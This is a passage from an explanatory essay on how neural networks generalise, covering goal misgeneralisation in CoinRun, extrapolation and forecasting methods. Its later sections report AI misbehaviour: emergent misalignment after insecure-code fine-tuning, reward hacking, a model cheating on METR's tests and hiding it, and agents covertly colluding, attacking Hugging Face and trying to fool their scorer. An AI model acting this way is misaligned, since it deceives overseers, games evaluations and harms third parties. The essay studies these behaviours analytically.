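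It is less clear why some solutions are more robust. The networks sampled by volume had weights that spread over more independent directions than AdamW's, and *The Grokked Illusion* attributes their resilience to this spread. Pascanu and colleagues found that Shampoo's networks used fewer independent directions in their internal activity, and attribute their better memory to this. Both explanations may be right, since the two experiments measured different quantities on different tasks, but neither is yet a general rule for predicting what an optimiser will do.

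### A general solution that training abandons

Even with the architecture, optimiser and data fixed, the solution can depend on when training stops. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues studied a version of the regression task that small transformers can solve almost optimally in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025). In this task, the network predicts the weighted sum of a list of numbers from examples in its prompt. They used lists of eight numbers instead of 20 and added noise to the sums.

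In the earlier experiments, each prompt used new hidden weights. Carroll and colleagues instead drew the hidden weights from a fixed collection of M possibilities, which they call tasks. A network can estimate the weights from the examples alone using ridge regression, a standard method that works for any task, or it can memorise the M tasks and average them, weighted by how well each fits the examples. For a finite M, memorising gives the lowest possible loss on the training distribution, but it fails on tasks outside the collection.

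Suppose each prompt has one hidden weight, the collection contains only −1 and 1, and the noise has a variance of 0.125, as in the experiment. If the hidden weight is 1 and the first example has an input x of 1 and an output y of 0.8, the memorising method estimates the weight as almost exactly 1, while ridge regression estimates it as xy/(x² + 0.125), or about 0.71. But if the hidden weight is 2 and the first example has an input of 1 and an output of 2, ridge regression gives about 1.78, while the memorising method still gives 1. After ten such examples, ridge regression gives 1.98, but the memorising method can never give more than 1.

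Carroll and colleagues trained transformers with 2.65 million weights on collections of between one and 32,768 tasks, and on an unlimited supply of tasks. With collections of intermediate size, the networks first moved towards ridge regression and got better at tasks they had never seen. They then specialised in the tasks in their collection and got worse at unseen ones. This change lowered the training loss because the specialised method predicts the training distribution better.

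Carroll and colleagues explain the sequence as a trade-off between loss and complexity that shifts during training. Ridge regression is less accurate but simpler, so it has the lower free energy at first, as rule A did in the example with two regions of weight space. Later, accuracy counts for more, and the more complex solution replaces ridge regression. They also estimated the learning coefficients of their networks and report that the measurements support this account. The account is still an analogy with Bayesian learning, because the theory describes what happens as the number of examples grows, and they apply it to growing training time instead.

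The result fits parts of all three views. Training moved towards the optimum, but it passed through a simpler solution first, so stopping earlier would have produced a network that used a different method. When the collection is large enough, a fully trained network can stay close to ridge regression, even though specialising would lower its loss slightly. The training loss kept improving while performance on unfamiliar tasks got worse, which is a problem for analysts.

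### Choosing a solution by changing the data

If the trade-off between loss and complexity determines which solution training finds, developers might be able to influence the result. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tried to do this by changing the training data.

In their main experiment, Wang and Murfet trained a small transformer to classify strings of brackets. The string "(())" is correctly nested and "))((" is not, although both contain two brackets of each kind. They left strings like "))((" out of the training data, so a network could get every training example right either by checking that the brackets nest properly or just by counting whether there are equal numbers of each kind. Testing a network on the excluded strings shows which rule it has learned, because they satisfy only the counting rule.

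The free energy formula implies that raising a solution's learning coefficient by 1 multiplies the odds against it by roughly n, the number of examples. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for data that would raise one rule's coefficient more than the other's. They took networks that had already learned one rule or the other and estimated how giving a particular training string more weight would change each rule's coefficient.

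Adding strings that were almost nested, such as "(())))", made the nesting rule more complex in this sense but barely changed the complexity of the counting rule. Both rules reject these strings, so adding more of them gives no evidence about which rule is right. With the original data, 100 networks with different seeds and data orders gave the right answer to 31% of the excluded strings on average. Most had learned to count and some had learned nesting. With extra almost-nested strings, however, all 100 learned to count, and the average fell to 0.4%.

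A second kind of string, with nearly equal numbers of the two brackets, had the opposite effect. The average rose to 49.7%, so more networks learned the nesting rule. Wang and Murfet had meant to make the counting rule more complex, but the strings instead reduced both coefficients, and reduced the one for nesting more. They suggest that their calculation, which assumes tiny changes to the data, may not hold for changes this large.

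The experiment is strong evidence that training examples can affect the choice between two rules even when both rules handle them correctly, but it is weaker evidence for the Bayesian explanation. A Bayesian learner with 100,000 examples would prefer one of two equally accurate rules by about 100,000 to 1 if their coefficients differed by only 1. Ordinary training on the original data sometimes produced one rule and sometimes the other, so unless their coefficients were almost identical, the seed and the order of the data also mattered. The method also requires networks that have learned each rule, and a developer may not have these for a rule that nobody has thought of.

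In another experiment, Wang and Murfet changed how strongly a small language model learned from repeated phrases. Such models usually develop a circuit that continues a repetition, for example by predicting "cat" after "the" if "the cat" appeared earlier. When training ignored the words that most encourage this circuit to form, it hardly formed. When those words counted two or four times as much, it formed sooner. This is less surprising than the result with brackets, because ignoring those words also removes much of the reward for having the circuit.

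### Why narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour

Language models give a more worrying example of data that fit two solutions. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, by training it further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't warn the user. The resulting model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave harmful advice, in conversations that had nothing to do with code. About 20% of its answers to a set of selected questions were misaligned, compared with almost none of the original model's. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

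When the users in the training examples said they needed insecure code for a security class, the fine-tuned model wrote the same kind of code but hardly misbehaved elsewhere. So what the model learned depended on both the answers in the examples and what the examples implied about the assistant.

A model could fit the original examples by learning "write insecure code" or "be harmful", and the narrower rule seems to be enough to fit them. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) investigated why models learn the broader one in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. They fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, which also produces broad misalignment, and tried to train a model to give bad advice only about medicine.

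Mixing in good advice on other subjects either left the models broadly misaligned or kept them from learning the bad medical advice. The researchers confined the bad advice to medicine by penalising the model whenever its answers on other subjects differed from the original model's. Training can therefore reach the narrow solution, even though ordinary fine-tuning doesn't find it.

The general solution was more efficient than the narrow one, reaching a lower loss for a weight change of the same size. It was also more stable, because random disturbances to the weight change raised its loss less. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model moved back towards general misalignment.

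The two-weight example suggests why efficiency would matter. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 1.8% of the time (log-odds of −4), and fine-tuning pushes it to give them half of the time on medical questions, which requires raising the log-odds by 4. One weight, a, raises the log-odds of a harmful answer by 4 per unit on every subject. Another, b, raises the log-odds by 2 per unit, but only on medical questions. Gradient descent from zero increases a twice as fast as b and stops at a = 0.8 and b = 0.4. On other subjects, the log-odds rise by 3.2, so the model gives harmful answers 31% of the time, although no training example concerned those subjects. Using b alone would require b = 2, which moves the weights more than twice as far from zero.

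The numbers here are invented, and a real model has billions of weights. But a language model is trained on a lot of text about malicious people, so it plausibly starts with a strong internal representation of harmfulness, while "harmful only about medicine" matches nothing common in that text. Soligo, Turner and colleagues later found that the general solution's direction also affected the model's predictions of ordinary pretraining text more than the narrow solution's did.

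These measurements come from a few openly available models and from fine-tuning that trained only a small number of added weights. They show that the general solution takes a smaller change to the weights and is more robust. This is a plausible reason for training to reach that solution, but not the only possible one. The measurements also illustrate how hard it is to judge simplicity by intuition. If a model already represents malice, learning general malice may take a smaller change than learning to give only bad medical advice, even though it looks like the larger lesson to a person. Experts surveyed before Betley and colleagues published their results did not predict them.

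## Predicting behaviour on inputs unlike the training data

Experts did not foresee emergent misalignment, and each of the three views suggests a different way to make better forecasts. If training drives systems towards the optimum, a forecaster can predict the behaviour that would score best on the new inputs. If training favours simple solutions, the forecaster can look for the simplest rule that fits the training data. If training can produce any of many adequate solutions, there may be no single behaviour to predict before training, so the forecaster has to train several networks and compare them, or find out how a particular network works.

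The video game CoinRun is a good test of these forecasts because, as in the corridor, the designers' goal and a simpler rule lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour afterwards.

### Agents that ran past the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun to measure how well agents handle levels they have never played. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching the obstacles in between. Only the coin gives a reward. Developers can generate as many levels as they want by computer, and with enough levels and training time, agents learned to play near-optimally on all of them.

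In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 game levels with a coin at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Agents trained with different random seeds did the same.

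Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent stays competent on unfamiliar inputs but pursues something other than the intended goal. If the agent is very capable, this could do more harm than if it had simply become incompetent and, for example, run into monsters. To tell the two failures apart, the researchers compare the explanation that an agent is heading for some goal with the explanation that it is following fixed reflexes. In a simple grid world, this test gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour to paths that led to the wrong place and 7% to paths that wandered. The researchers had scripted these paths themselves, and they say that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

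Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the main experiment. Their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a script that moved and jumped to the right at random. The script often succeeded because the coin often lay on the way. They attribute the difference to the trained agent being better at staying alive. In one level, the agent had the coin in view behind it but kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

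When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents went for the coin much more often, and more randomisation helped further. A separate replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spread the training coins evenly over the rightmost fifth of each level. The resulting agent could find coins anywhere, including on the left, where it had never seen one. So the training levels don't have to include every coin position the agent will meet later, as long as always going right fails often enough in them.

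How often is enough depends on the task. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the mouse learned to go to that corner wherever the cheese was. The researchers then trained it with the cheese at random places in a region around the corner. The mouse kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large, perhaps because a mouse that heads for the corner still ends up near the cheese.

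An agent can also learn to pursue something that was only a means to the intended goal. In a third game, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so looking for keys helped the agent earn reward. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the icons in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it was carrying.

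### Calculating which rule wins

Levine's open problem about a one-dimensional CoinRun is to calculate in advance the probability, over random initial weights, that a trained two-layer network heads right when the coin is on the left. Mathematicians can already do this for linear policies and, under extra assumptions, for infinitely wide networks.

The input encoding determines how a linear policy behaves on inputs unlike its training data. Suppose a policy computes a + bs and moves right if the result is positive, where s is 0.5 when the coin is to the right and −0.5 when it is to the left. If the coin is always to the right in training, each step of gradient descent raises b half as much as a. The loss never reaches zero, so both weights keep growing, and a ends up about twice as large as b whatever their initial values were. When the coin is on the left, the policy therefore computes about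 2b − 0.5b, which is positive, so it still moves right.

If s is instead 2 or −2, each step raises b twice as much as a. With the coin on the left, the policy then computes a − 4a, which is negative, so it goes to the coin. Every training run ends at "go to the coin" with this encoding and at "go right" with the first, although the two encodings carry the same information and no training episode distinguishes the rules.

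Misplaced coins change the result, but only after enough training steps. In this example, training uses the first encoding, starts both weights at zero, and takes steps of size 1 on the average loss over all episodes. If the coin is on the left in 0.1% of episodes, the policy moves away from it for about the first 7,000 steps and towards it after that. If the coin is on the left in 2% of episodes, the change comes after about 250 steps. Stopping after 1,000 steps would therefore produce the wrong rule at 0.1% and the right one at 2%.

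Predicting behaviour on inputs unlike the training data is much harder when a network has a hidden layer, because the layer re-encodes the input and the encoding it learns can depend on the initial weights. For a hidden layer of finite width, the problem is still unsolved, even when the coin never moves in training.

### What networks do far from their training data

A forecaster may not need to know which rule a network has learned if most networks do the same thing on very unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets of images and text in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023). The more the test inputs differed from the training data, the closer the predictions usually came to a constant. This constant was often close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier trained on equal numbers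 of ten kinds of object, that prediction is a 10% probability for each kind.

Each layer of a network multiplies the incoming activity by its weights and adds biases, which don't depend on the input. Kang and colleagues found that unfamiliar inputs produced activity that matched the weights poorly, so the signal shrank from layer to layer until the biases dominated the output. In the networks they examined, the biases alone gave close to the best prediction possible without using the input.

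Developers can use this to make a network cautious. Suppose a system earns 1 point for labelling an image correctly, loses 4 for a wrong label and gets 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common labels, a blind guess earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the points for each choice. As they added noise to the images, its predictions moved towards −3.5 for every label and stayed near 0 for declining, so it declined more often. An ordinary classifier almost never declined, because its training objective never made declining the right answer. Each network's objective therefore helped predict its behaviour on noisy images, although neither had trained on such images.

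However, a network's predictions can move away from the constant when someone alters images to fool it. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs behaved as expected when Kang and colleagues blurred the faces, but it predicted higher ages when they added speckles. They suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. They don't yet know in general which kinds of unfamiliar input will produce the constant.

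Networks that predict a number with no upper limit can behave quite differently. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied ReLU networks trained to reproduce mathematical functions. Outside the training range, the predictions quickly became straight lines in every direction away from the origin. Suppose such a network learns x² from values of x between −1 and 1 and matches the curve's height and slope at x = 1. It will then predict about 5 instead of 9 at x = 3, and about 19 instead of 100 at x = 10.

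Xu and colleagues proved this for infinitely wide two-layer networks, and their experiments showed the same pattern in networks of many ordinary widths and depths. If the true function is linear, the networks can extrapolate it correctly, but only if the training data extend in all directions. They failed when one input had the same value throughout training. Xu and colleagues connect this failure to misleading correlations. If every camel in a collection of photographs stands in a desert, some combinations of animal and background are missing, and a network trained on the collection may extrapolate wrongly to them.

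The two results are compatible because the inputs are unfamiliar in different ways. A noisy photograph is still a grid of pixels with limited brightness, and the theorem of Kang and colleagues assumes inputs of limited size. In the theorem of Xu and colleagues, the input grows without limit, so the signal grows with it. Either result is easy to extend wrongly. In *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026), the measured predictions of networks built from GELUs, smoother relatives of ReLUs, kept growing in both directions, even though a single GELU flattens out on one side.

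Neither regularity would have helped much with CoinRun. The test levels rearranged the same walls, monsters and coins as the training levels, so there was little reason for the signal to fade, and the agent acted confidently on a familiar cue.

### Accuracy and agreement on the line

For this milder kind of unfamiliarity, accuracy on the usual test is often a good guide to accuracy on the unfamiliar inputs. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, mostly on images, and tested them on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They plotted one accuracy against the other on a scale where the step from 98% to 99% is larger than the step from 50% to 51%. For many pairs of datasets, the models fell almost exactly on a straight line. For a new collection of small photographs made in nearly the same way as the original, the line explained 99.7% of the variation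 between models.

Suppose two models score 80% and 98% on the usual test, and 63% and 94% on unfamiliar photographs. The line through these results predicts that a model scoring 90% on the usual test will score about 78% on the unfamiliar photographs. Miller and colleagues found that neural networks and much older methods could lie on the same line. Training for longer or on more data moved a model along it.

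This is compatible with the large differences between repeated runs in D'Amour and colleagues' experiments. The models on the line range from very poor to very good, so a two-point difference in accuracy between copies of one network has little effect on the line. The line also predicts only how many mistakes a model will make, so two models at the same point on it can fail on different photographs.

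The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data does not hold for every dataset. In one dataset, the task is to detect tumours in tissue samples from several hospitals. Models that scored 95% on samples from the training hospitals scored between about 50%, which is no better than guessing, and 95% at a new hospital. The variation remained after Miller and colleagues averaged ten runs of each model, so the random seed could not have been the only cause. For wildlife photographs from new camera locations, the line explained 88% of the variation in accuracy among networks pretrained on other images, but only 54% among networks trained from scratch.

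A forecaster can check for such a breakdown without knowing the right answers for the new inputs. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) measures how often pairs of networks give the same answer. When accuracy follows a line, agreement tends to follow one too, with nearly the same slope and position. Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 92% of familiar photographs and 82% of unfamiliar ones, and another pair on 85% and 70%. These figures determine a line, and a network with 90% accuracy on familiar photographs should get about 78% of the unfamiliar ones right. If many pairs don't fall on a line, the forecaster should expect the method to fail. The paper reports success on a wide range of networks and datasets but does not claim the pattern is universal.

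Models that do better on familiar inputs can do worse on unfamiliar ones. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) found this pattern in several real datasets. Researchers usually choose between models by their scores on familiar data, so in these cases they would reject the models that do best on unfamiliar data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) identifies one cause, a combination of wrong labels in the training data and many features that are irrelevant to the task. A network can memorise a mislabelled photograph by its irrelevant details, which does little harm until those details change. Adding more data of the same kind can make the problem worse.

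### Forecasting from the objective

The easiest forecast doesn't require a trained network. The forecaster writes down the score used in training, works out which behaviour would maximise it on the new inputs, and predicts that behaviour. This works for ordinary CoinRun levels, where agents learned near-optimal play, and for the network that abstained from labelling noisy images.

The agent fails when the coin is moved because "go right" and "go to the coin" earned the same reward in training. Anyone who predicts that it will go to the coin is relying on the designers' intention, which the agent never received. The agent that hoarded keys is a similar case. It earned the same reward for opening chests in both kinds of maze, and collecting useless keys only delayed that reward, but training had rarely penalised collecting them.

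A forecaster can check in advance whether the training objective favours one candidate rule over another by counting the training situations in which the two lead to different actions and adding up the reward at stake. If the total is zero, the objective can't be used to predict which rule the system will learn. If it is small, the prediction depends on how long training lasts, as it does for the linear policy with 0.1% of coins on the left. The check takes little effort, but it only covers rules that somebody has thought of.

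### Forecasting from simplicity

One way to forecast behaviour is to list the rules that fit the training data, rank them by simplicity and predict that the system will follow the simplest. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn proxies that use features simpler for the network than the intended ones, or proxies that provide feedback more often. "Go right" plausibly fits the first description and "collect keys" the second. But neither description provides a way to rank the rules before training, and in the case of the linear policy, rescaling an input is enough to reverse the ranking.

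Experience with similar networks can help predict how a network will behave on inputs unlike its training data. In another maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Anyone who knew about the preference for colour over shape that Hubinger described in his talk could have predicted this, although the preference might not hold for other networks.

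Even a single agent can learn two different proxies. The CoinRun agents had two outputs that shared most of the network: an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimates were high near the end wall whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor went through it all 114 times it got there, though it would have stopped at the wall if it had followed the critic. So the actor had learned to go right, while the critic had learned to predict reward near the wall, even though both had trained on the same levels. A forecast based on one simplest rule for the whole agent would have been wrong about one of them.

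Simplicity can also be measured, but usually too late to help with prediction. In their 2026 work on brackets, Wang and Murfet did make forecasts before training, by calculating which extra strings would favour one rule over the other. But only one of the two calculations worked as planned, and both required networks that had already learned each rule. Similarly, researchers showed that general misalignment takes a smaller change to a language model's weights than giving bad advice only about medicine, but they first had to train a model of each kind.

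### Forecasting from repeated training

A developer can train several copies of a network with different seeds and give them stress tests, inputs on which plausible rules lead to different answers, instead of reasoning about which rule the network will learn. Researchers used this method to discover that some copies of BERT relied on overlapping words much more than others. The computing time grows with the number of copies. Each of Langosco and colleagues' runs took about 30 hours on one graphics processor, so twenty runs would take about 600 hours.

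The number of copies limits how rare a behaviour the method can detect. If none of twenty copies misbehaves, the true share of copies that misbehave could still be as high as 14%, because at that share all twenty would behave well about 5% of the time. With a hundred well-behaved copies, the corresponding limit is 3%.

These limits hold only for further runs of exactly the same procedure. The results show how much the initial weights and data order matter, but not what would happen with another optimiser, another input encoding or a slightly different set of examples. In the linear policy, every seed leads to "go right" if the coin's direction is encoded as 0.5 or −0.5. A developer who tried a thousand seeds would find no variation, although changing the encoding to 2 or −2 would reverse the behaviour.

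Agreement between copies can also mean that they share a mistake. Langosco and colleagues' agents agreed across seeds, and they were all ignoring the coin. Similarly, if twenty ReLU networks learn x² between −1 and 1, they may all predict a value near 5 at x = 3, where the correct value is 9. The small spread would make this wrong prediction look reliable.

Rocha and colleagues report an example of this using a radial chirp, a wave whose ripples get closer together or further apart with distance from the centre. They tested points far outside the training region. For 56.3% of them, a system that had recovered the exact formula could determine the answer from the training data. Ensembles of neural networks gave confident but wrong answers at these points. Another common method, which treats points as more uncertain the further they are from the data, rated these points the most uncertain,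 even though the data was enough to determine their answers. Rocha and colleagues conclude that a model's estimates of its own errors are trustworthy only if the model uses the same kind of rule as the process that generated the data. One formula is limited evidence for such a broad claim, but it shows that agreement among an ensemble's networks doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

### Training networks to disagree

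If ordinary training runs all produce models that make the same mistake, a developer can deliberately train for different solutions, and Armstrong and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Damien Teney and colleagues train a collection of networks and add a penalty when the networks' gradients point in similar directions, which pushes each network to rely on different features. DivDis, a method by Lee, Yao and Finn, trains one network with several sets of outputs, called heads. All the heads have to fit the training labels, but they are penalised if one head's answers on a second, unlabelled set of inputs strongly predict another's.

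The camel photographs show how the second method works. Suppose every camel in the training data stands on sand and every cow on grass, while the unlabelled photographs show each animal equally often on each background. If both heads go by the background, each head's answer reveals the other's, which is one bit of information per photograph. If one head goes by the background and the other by the animal, knowing one answer doesn't help predict the other, and the penalty is zero. Training therefore favours a pair of heads that follow different rules. A person can then look at photographs on which the heads disagree and choose the head that is right.

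The method only works if the two rules give different answers on some of the unlabelled photographs. If those photographs also showed camels only on sand, a head that recognised animals and a head that recognised backgrounds would still give identical answers, and the penalty would push the heads to differ in some other way. The developer therefore needs a sample of the unfamiliar inputs before the system is in use. Even then, the method lists possible rules but does not predict which one ordinary training would find.

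Armstrong and colleagues applied the idea to CoinRun with a proprietary algorithm called ACE. Their agent first trained on ordinary levels, then explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without reward. ACE produced two candidate goals, corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. In one version, the agent pursued the average of both goals. In the other, a person chose between the goals after looking at an image of success for each.

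| Agent | Test levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Script that moves right at random | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both candidate goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person picked the goal | 71.70% |

The version with human help went back for a coin in a level where the ordinary agent had stayed at the wall. But it still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, and unlike the ordinary agent, it had trained for 100,000 extra steps on levels with moved coins. Other researchers can't easily check the result because the algorithm is proprietary. The game is also an easy case, because two candidate goals are enough. A household robot might have learned any of dozens of rules for what counts as rubbish, and a person would have to understand how they differ to choose between them.

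### Forecasting from the mechanism

The most direct approach is to work out how a trained network computes its outputs, and then what the same computation would do with new inputs. This has succeeded for small networks that add numbers on a clock face, whose method researchers could write as a formula. The approach is laborious and can begin only after training, but it applies to the actual network that people will use, so it can detect a mistake that every copy shares.

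One common technique is a probe, a simple formula that estimates some property from a network's internal activity, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. Levine warns that a probe can detect something that only correlates with what the network uses. In CoinRun, a probe for "the character is near the coin" might work perfectly on the training levels even if the network represented only the distance to the end wall. To find out what the network uses, researchers have to intervene. In activation patching, they replace part of the network's activity with values recorded on a different input and check whether the behaviour changes.

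Levine cites intervention experiments by Arditi and colleagues on several publicly available chat models, in which a single direction in the internal activity largely determined whether the model refused a request. Stronger activity in that direction predicted refusal, and adding or removing it turned refusal on or off. A forecaster could measure how strongly an unfamiliar request activates the direction, before the model answers, to help predict whether it will refuse. But refusal is only one behaviour, and most behaviours probably depend on many internal structures together. Researchers have found tens of thousands of candidate structures in a language model with a billion weights.

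The CoinRun agents show how a partial understanding of an agent's internals can mislead. Langosco and colleagues traced which pixels most affected the critic's estimates. The end wall mattered at least as much as the coin, but they found it hard to tell whether particular objects raised or lowered the estimates. Comparing scenes with and without a coin gave a clearer result, with the coin making no discernible difference to the critic's estimates. Someone who saw this result before the test could have correctly predicted that the agent would run past the coin. They might also have predicted that it would stop at the wall, and only the test with a permeable wall showed that it wouldn't.

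## Whether trained agents pursue reward or the habits that earned it

The CoinRun agents saw only the screen, so they couldn't reason about where their rewards came from. A language model is trained on text about tests, training and graders (the programs, models or people that score its work) before it receives its first reward, so it can learn to work out what a grader will check and aim for that. Christiano expects training to favour this kind of reasoning, while Turner expects reward to strengthen whatever computations led to it. We can compare these expectations with evidence from 2025 and 2026 on how capable models behave.

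### Three explanations for the same behaviour

Suppose developers train a model to repair faulty programs and reward it whenever the repaired program passes a set of tests. By the end of training, its repairs nearly always pass. The model may have learned to seek reward, and make the tests pass because it expects the grader to reward that. It may instead pursue a proxy for reward, such as making tests pass, whether or not doing so is rewarded. Or it may have a set of habits with no common aim, such as rerunning the tests after every change and checking for empty inputs, each of which applies in a particular kind of situation.

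As long as the tasks and the scoring stay the same, all three explanations predict the same behaviour. They differ when something changes.

| Change | Model that seeks reward | Model that wants tests to pass | Model with a bundle of habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| It learns that the grader now scores readability and ignores the tests | Starts writing readable code | Keeps making tests pass | Mostly works as before |
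| Nobody scores the work | Has no clear target | Keeps making tests pass | Works as before on familiar tasks |
| The task comes without tests | Looks for something else the grader might check | May write tests of its own | Does what it did on the most similar training tasks |

If the developers kept training with the new scoring, all three models might eventually write readable code. Only the reward-seeker would change as soon as it believed the scoring had changed, before earning any reward under the new rule.

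A reward-seeker is hard to predict when nobody scores its work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the approval the model was seeking is then undefined. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that such a model may keep following whatever incentives it encounters in deployment, which would make it easier to control than a model with a long-term goal of its own.

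A real model may fit more than one of these descriptions. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree, and the degree can vary with the setting. For instance, a model might reason about graders in programming tasks that resemble its training, but follow simple rules for satisfying the user in ordinary chat.

### Reward hacking that spread beyond its training

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models that learned reward hacking in training similar to that of commercial systems. Højmark and colleagues cite it as evidence that such training increases misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. They think this happens because the models come to treat getting the grader's approval and doing the task as different targets.

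The spread of misbehaviour beyond the training tasks counts against the narrowest version of the habit explanation, in which the model learned only to cheat the tests in a particular way on one kind of programming task. But a model can also misbehave elsewhere without seeking reward, as GPT-4o did after training on insecure code, probably because it had learned to be harmful in general.

A behaviour can also spread within one setting but not to others. *The behavioral selection model* mentions an Anthropic model that pursued reward hacking when it wrote code but behaved as intended in chat. That looks like a habit tied to programming, but two other explanations also fit. A reward-seeker would do the same if it believed that graders reward cheating in code and good behaviour in chat. So would a model that aimed to make tests pass, because a chat has no tests.

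In inoculation prompting, developers change the training instructions to ask for the behaviour that the grader rewards, so that cheating no longer goes against the instructions. Højmark and colleagues report that this partly prevents the wider misbehaviour, though models can still generalise in unwanted ways. As with the insecure code requested for a security class, what the model learns depends on both the behaviour and what the instructions imply.

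### Cheating on a test of long tasks

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Sometimes the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers instead of solving the problem.

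| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 40 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those attempts are left out and 70% if cheating counts as success. The same behaviour therefore gives a time horizon below 40 hours, exactly 40 hours or above 40 hours. This is how METR's three estimates can differ so much, and METR doesn't consider any of them robust.

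The cheating is consistent with several explanations. The model might seek reward and expect the grader to accept the result, it might want the hidden tests to pass, or it might have a habit of looking for hidden tests because doing so earned reward in training. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. METR could learn more by giving the model the same tasks after convincing it that the grader would detect cheating and count it as failure. A reward-seeker would then cheat much less, while a model with a fixed habit would keep cheating.

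METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported such incidents, since this suggests OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. Less visible cheating could therefore mean that a model had lost a bad habit or that it had become better at predicting what graders notice.

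### Agents that tried to understand their scorer

The incident that reveals the most about motives happened in July 2026, when OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

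According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI at first reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the agents' messages and recorded reasoning and concluded instead that their main aim seemed to be understanding how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, and this seemed to be the main motive for about 60%. For another 30% or so, the main motive was finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts. An AI system made these classifications, and METR didn't have time to check them in detail.

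How the agents handled the answers they already had is more informative than these percentages. They had worked out how to produce the answers the test asked for, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained in an unintended way, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check, and the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the answers.

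A model that simply wanted the right answer would have stopped once it had one. These agents kept going because of a false belief about the scorer, so the test's actual scoring can't explain their behaviour. Their persistence is strong evidence against the simplest proxy explanation, but weaker evidence against habits, since training could also have taught the agents to look for ways around checks. OpenAI says agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, so their cooperation may have been a habit too. METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour.

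Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which an agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't do. Several reasoned that their score was already lost, so they had little to give up. But METR found many that gave up a real chance of success, and at least one had a very large budget left when it agreed to end its run. These agents may have had a general habit of helping other agents, or may have cared about the whole group's scores.

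METR sampled agents that used the message board, and many of them had impossible tasks, so its findings provide little evidence about agents that could solve their tasks in the intended way. Recorded reasoning is also an imperfect guide to motives. In tests by Højmark and colleagues, two versions of a model reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

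### Consistent and inconsistent errors

All three explanations assume that a model's failures have some pattern. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, investigated how much of a pattern there is. They gave models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

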